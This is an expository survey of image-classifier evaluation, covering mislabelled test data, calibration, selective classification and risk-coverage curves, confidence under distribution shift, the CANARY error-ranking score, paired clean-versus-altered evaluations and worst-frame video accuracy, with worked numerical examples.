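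Keeping only the images whose labels match a strong model's predictions, as in CIFAR-10-Neg, is much less work. But it also removes correctly labelled images that the model misclassifies, which favours that model and similar ones. Removing every image whose label none of Guo's 66 classifiers predicted would remove about 1,100 wrongly labelled images and 700 correctly labelled ones. Filtering is easier to justify for training data. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of ImageNet's training images whose labels didn't match a strong model's predictions, and a ResNet-50 trained on the rest gained about a percentage point of accuracy.

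An evaluator who can't check any labels could discard the most extreme losses and average the rest of the tail. With the losses sorted from largest to smallest, dropping the first j of the worst k gives:

trimmed tail loss = [L_(j+1) + … + L_(k)] / (k − j)

Suppose that in the opening example the 200 mislabelled images each have a loss of 11.5 and the other 300 images in the worst 5% have an average loss of 3. The ordinary tail loss is 6.4, and trimming the 200 images with the largest losses lowers it to 3.0. This works only because those are exactly the mislabelled images. A confident error on a correctly labelled image also has an extreme loss, so trimming would hide it, even though it may be the failure that matters most to a user.

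Loss alone can't distinguish mislabeled images from correctly labeled but atypical ones. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images had shuffled labels and another 20% were atypical. By the end of ordinary training, the networks gave similarly low probabilities to the labels of both groups. The groups separated when D'souza and colleagues added altered copies of the images with the lowest probabilities, because the extra examples helped the networks learn the atypical images but not the shuffled labels. This method only works on images the network trains on, so it can't identify wrong labels in a held-out test set.

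Capping each image's loss is a milder alternative. A cap of 6.91, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes, gives a tail loss of 4.6 in the example. Wrong labels still inflate the tail loss, but confident errors on correctly labelled images still count towards it.

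## Can failures on individual images be predicted?

A hospital may know that its X-ray classifier is wrong on 5% of images without knowing which ones. If a warning reliably flagged doubtful results, a radiologist could check those and accept the rest. Researchers call this selective classification. It requires giving each prediction a score that tends to be lower when the prediction is wrong. The usual score is confidence, the highest probability the classifier gives to any class.

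### Calibration

A classifier has good calibration if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. To measure this, evaluators sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

calibration error = the sum over all bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

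Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The result depends partly on the bins. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out, and small bins, like small groups, show gaps by chance.

A low calibration error doesn't mean that confidence can be used to identify which predictions are wrong. A classifier that is right on 90% of images and gives every prediction 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions.

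### Risk and coverage

An evaluator can test whether confidence separates right from wrong predictions by accepting only predictions whose confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of images with accepted predictions, and selective risk is the error rate on those images. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered gives a risk-coverage curve.

Suppose two models each label eight of ten images correctly. The table shows where each model's two errors rank when its predictions are sorted from most to least confident.

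| Model | Positions of the errors | Risk at 100% coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9th and 10th | 20% | 0% | 0.031 |
| B | 3rd and 9th | 20% | 12.5% | 0.164 |

The models have the same accuracy, but if each classifies only the eight images it is most confident about, A makes no errors and B makes one. The area under the curve is the average of the risks at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% coverage. B's error on its third most confident image raises the risk at every later step until the other error is included, and accounts for most of the difference in area between the models.

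A less accurate model tends to have a larger area even if it ranks its predictions perfectly, so evaluators often subtract the smallest area possible at the model's accuracy to get the excess area. A gives all its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions, so its excess area is 0, while B's is 0.133. Another common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 1 for A and 0.56 for B, and random scores would give 0.5.

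Calibration and ranking can change separately. With two classes, for example, adjusting the temperature changes every confidence score but not the order of the scores, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same.

A user can also choose the threshold to meet a target error rate. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used 1,000 labelled images to find rules that would keep the error rate on accepted images below 5%, with 95% confidence. The best rule used entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread over the classes. It accepted 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The error rate was well below the target because the calculation leaves a wide margin for sampling error and for the 315 rules considered. The guarantee covers only images from the same distribution as the 1,000 labelled images.

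### Confidence under distribution shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images kept calibration error low only under mild distortion. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone.

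Some newer networks become better calibrated under shift because they start out underconfident. On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, which was 86.2% accurate, and 0.038 for an older vision transformer, which was 81.8% accurate. On ImageNet-V2, calibration error was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet for the three newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the three older ones.

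The newer networks' improvement comes partly from two errors that offset each other. The networks are underconfident before the shift, and their confidence then falls less than their accuracy. For example, if a shift lowers a network's accuracy from 86% to 76% and its average confidence from 77% to 71%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 5. The pattern also depends on the data. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on photographs of skin lesions and distorted the test photographs, calibration error rose with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt.

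Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and camera-trap locations. Under shift, models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks such as CLIP were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles were better calibrated than single models. For single models, fitting the temperature on ID images plus unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten ID images, improved calibration under shift. It often worsened calibration on ID images, probably because it lowers confidence on all images. In ensembles, adding the texture photographs often worsened calibration under shift as well.

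Vision-language models can have small calibration errors even on shifted images. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average error of 0.039 for a zero-shot model on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and 0.020 after tuning with its method, on the classes used for tuning. The satellite models in *Beyond Accuracy* had a calibration error about ten times as large under heavy cloud, and ensembles removed only part of it. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

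Formal guarantees fitted on clean images can fail under shift too. Conformal prediction gives each image a set of labels instead of one, with sets large enough to include the right label for a chosen share of images, such as 90%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that sets from standard conformal prediction included the right label for 87% of ImageNet images under the mildest random noise and 50% under the strongest.

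Confidence is also an unreliable guide to how many predictions in an unlabelled set are wrong. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images above it equals the validation accuracy. It then uses the share of new images above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy, including this one, on 29 shifted data sets with 1,444 models. Most methods did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

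Confidence values that give a wrong estimate of accuracy can still rank individual images by how likely the classifier is to get them wrong. If a shift lowered every confidence by the same amount, a fixed threshold would give the wrong accuracy estimate, but the order of the predictions would stay the same.

### CANARY: adding a check on the image's features

Before its final layer, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 represents an image as 768 numbers, called features. Confidence reduces these to one number, so the features can change in many ways without changing the confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, from October 2026, introduces CANARY, a score that uses some of the information confidence leaves out.

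CANARY uses principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It removes those directions because much of the variation in them separates the classes and therefore already affects confidence. The remaining part of the features is the residual. For a new image, CANARY measures the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the stored training images in the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.

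CANARY then converts both signals to percentiles, so that they share a scale. Let s_m be the share of correctly classified validation images whose confidence is no higher than the new image's, and s_r the share whose distance is larger. The score is:

CANARY score = w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

A higher score means that the prediction is more likely to be right. The weight w comes from clean validation images and was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the five main networks, so confidence counts for more than distance. With w = 0.8, an image with s_m = 0.6 and s_r = 0.02 scores −1.19, and one with s_m = 0.4 and s_r = 0.5 scores −0.87. The second image scores higher, even though the classifier is less confident about it, because the first is very unusual for its predicted class.

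The choice of distance matters. Gogulapati used a simpler distance, from an image's full feature vector to the average for the predicted class. Adding it to confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.881. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* finds that distances of this kind mostly repeat the information in confidence. Gogulapati's method of combining the signals may also have contributed to the drop, since it was designed to produce accurate error probabilities rather than a good ranking.

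The CANARY tests used 77 shifted sets (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C), with ObjectNet as a further check. All settings were chosen using in-distribution (ID) images. The table gives the AUROC of confidence alone, then the change when CANARY replaces it. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over its 75 sets.

| Network | ImageNet, confidence only | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
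|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.856 (+0.001) | 0.684 (+0.002) | 0.827 (+0.002) | 0.822 (0.000) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.843 (+0.001) | 0.554 (+0.002) | 0.824 (+0.006) | 0.810 (+0.002) |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.832 (+0.008) | 0.669 (+0.011) | 0.820 (+0.019) | 0.794 (+0.015) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.855 (+0.004) | 0.698 (+0.014) | 0.837 (+0.015) | 0.818 (+0.008) |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.835 (+0.008) | 0.624 (+0.016) | 0.813 (+0.028) | 0.802 (+0.017) |

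Except on ImageNet-A, confidence ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones almost as well under shift as on clean images. Accepting only predictions above a confidence threshold is still less safe under shift, because the classifier makes more errors and more of them pass the threshold, even if the AUROC is unchanged.

CANARY's gains are consistent but mostly small. Its excess area was no worse than confidence's in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and shifted set, and its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 lower. It reduced the error rate on accepted images, averaged over the shifted sets and all levels of coverage, by about 1 percentage point for EfficientNet-B4 and 0.04 points for ViT-B/16. The largest gain was on ImageNet-R, where EfficientNet-B4's average error rate fell by about 3 points.

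CANARY tends to help most when a network's confidence has a low AUROC on clean images, so an evaluator can estimate the benefit before seeing any shifted data. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining data, the one with a clean-image AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.0008 in AUROC on shifted images with CANARY, while the one with 0.865 gained 0.0042. The evidence for the general pattern comes from nine ImageNet networks.

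CANARY had the lowest excess area of 20 methods in 308 of the 385 combinations, but 375 of the 385 involve synthetic corruptions. It compared less well with the other methods on natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, fDBD, which uses the distance from an image's features to the decision boundary, beat CANARY on all five networks. On ObjectNet, CANARY had the lowest excess area only for EfficientNet-B4. But fDBD had a larger excess area than plain confidence in 332 of the 385 combinations, so CANARY is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what shift to expect.

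CANARY can't detect an error when the image's residual is typical of the wrong class. It also missed many errors on ImageNet-A, where its AUROC for ResNet-50 was 0.556, close to chance. The AUROC covers errors at every level of confidence, so a higher AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that CANARY catches more of the most confident ones. The method also needs the network's features for its training images, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial model.

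### Following the same image from clean to altered

Another way to study individual failures is to test the classifier twice on each image, once clean and once altered, and keep the two results together. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, divide the results of such a paired evaluation into five outcomes:

| Outcome | Clean image | Altered image |
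|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong |
| Correction | Wrong | Right |
| Persistent error | Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer |
| Changed error | Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer |
| Retained correctness | Right | Right |

Accuracy on the clean images is the share of harmful flips plus the share of retained correctness. Accuracy on the altered images is the share of corrections plus the share of retained correctness. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

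accuracy drop = harmful flips − corrections

Suppose the accuracy of two classifiers falls from 80% to 70%. The first has harmful flips on 10% of the images and no corrections, while the second has harmful flips on 25% and corrections on 15%. Although the accuracy drop is the same, the alteration turns two and a half times as many correct answers into errors for the second classifier.

Even the five counts can omit information that matters to a user who accepts only confident predictions. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images and a confidence threshold of 80%. The classifier is right about both clean images, with confidences of 90% and 60%. On the altered versions, it is right about one with 60% confidence and wrong about the other with 80%. If the image that started at 90% stays correct, the user loses a correct answer because its confidence has fallen below the threshold. If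 that image becomes wrong, the user accepts an error in place of a correct answer. Both cases have one harmful flip and one retained correct answer, so only the records for each image can distinguish them.

Without those matched records, the counts can still narrow the possibilities. Wei and colleagues prove that the number of images in each class that were classified correctly both times limits the share that stay correct but fall below the threshold as tightly as all five counts do. For accepted correct answers that become accepted errors, all five counts gave a narrower range than the correct-both-times counts alone in 195 of 450 combinations of model and condition.

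### The worst of the nearby video frames

An early paired measure used video, where small changes occur naturally. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four people compared each neighbouring frame with the chosen one and removed about 19% of the pairs because the neighbour looked clearly different or had the wrong label.

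A classifier's worst-frame accuracy is the share of these sets in which it labels every similar frame correctly:

worst-frame accuracy = 1 − the average over all sets of the largest zero-one loss on any similar frame

The table shows percentage accuracy on the chosen frame and on the worst similar frame. The two test sets come from different video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB.

| Classifier | ImageNet-Vid, chosen | ImageNet-Vid, worst | YouTube-BB, chosen | YouTube-BB, worst |
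|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 67.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152 fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 84.7 |

Across 45 classifiers, the median drop in accuracy was 16 points on the first set and 10 on the second. Fine-tuning on video frames greatly raised accuracy, but on ImageNet-Vid it left the drop for ResNet-50 almost unchanged. To test whether flaws from video compression caused the drops, Shankar and colleagues also trained networks on noisy, blurred or compressed images. The median drops were still about 16 and 17 points.

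In this measure, corrections should be rare, because the classifier would have to miss the chosen frame and get all its neighbours right, so the drop is close to the share of harmful flips. A drop of 10 or 16 points doesn't mean that a typical neighbouring frame is that much harder. If a classifier had an independent 1% chance of failing on each of 20 neighbours, it would fail on at least one 18% of the time. Shankar and colleagues mention earlier work in which the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away, when the worst frame was not singled out. The worst frame matters most for a system that acts on every frame, such as a self-driving car, while a system that can wait could combine its answers over several frames.

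### Choosing images for physical tests

Synthetic changes are easy to apply, but testing a classifier on real camera images requires taking photographs. Wei and colleagues asked whether a classifier's response to synthetically corrupted images could show which images are worth photographing. They used existing datasets in which researchers had rephotographed 1,000 ImageNet pictures, either from a screen under 54 conditions or from prints under 162.

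For each of 44 classifiers, 18 corrupted copies were made of every image it labelled correctly when clean, using nine types of corruption at two strengths. An image's score is the average probability that the classifier gives the true class on those copies, and the images with the lowest scores rank as riskiest. The table shows the share of all failures a tester would find by photographing only the riskiest 20% of images. It covers the conditions that Wei and colleagues call mild, in which the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy.

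| Ranking | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Average over corrupted copies | 67% | 45% |
| Average over copies with ordinary changes in geometry and brightness | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Random choice (expected) | 20% | 20% |

Both averages use 18 copies, so the advantage of the corrupted copies doesn't come from averaging over more copies. It could come from the types of change or from their strength, since the two sets differ in both.

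The score also depends on the particular image, not just its class. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the AUROC for telling failures from successes fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 on screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 on prints. But for a tester photographing only 10% of the printed images, ranking them by the average probability across the corrupted copies worked less well than ranking them by how far the probability fell from the clean image, or by how many of the copies the classifier got wrong.

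The method requires less photography but 18 more predictions per image. It also starts from images that the classifier is known to label correctly, so it can help someone plan a test but cannot be used to predict whether the classifier will mislabel a new, unlabelled photograph. Wei and colleagues first explored the idea on the same images they used for evaluation, but its advantage over clean confidence remained when they swapped the development and evaluation halves of the data.

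Under the extreme print conditions, where average accuracy was below 20%, the ranking was hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. A better ranking could not have helped much, because if a classifier fails on 90% of the photographs, even a perfect ranking places only 22% of the failures in the first 20% of the photographs.
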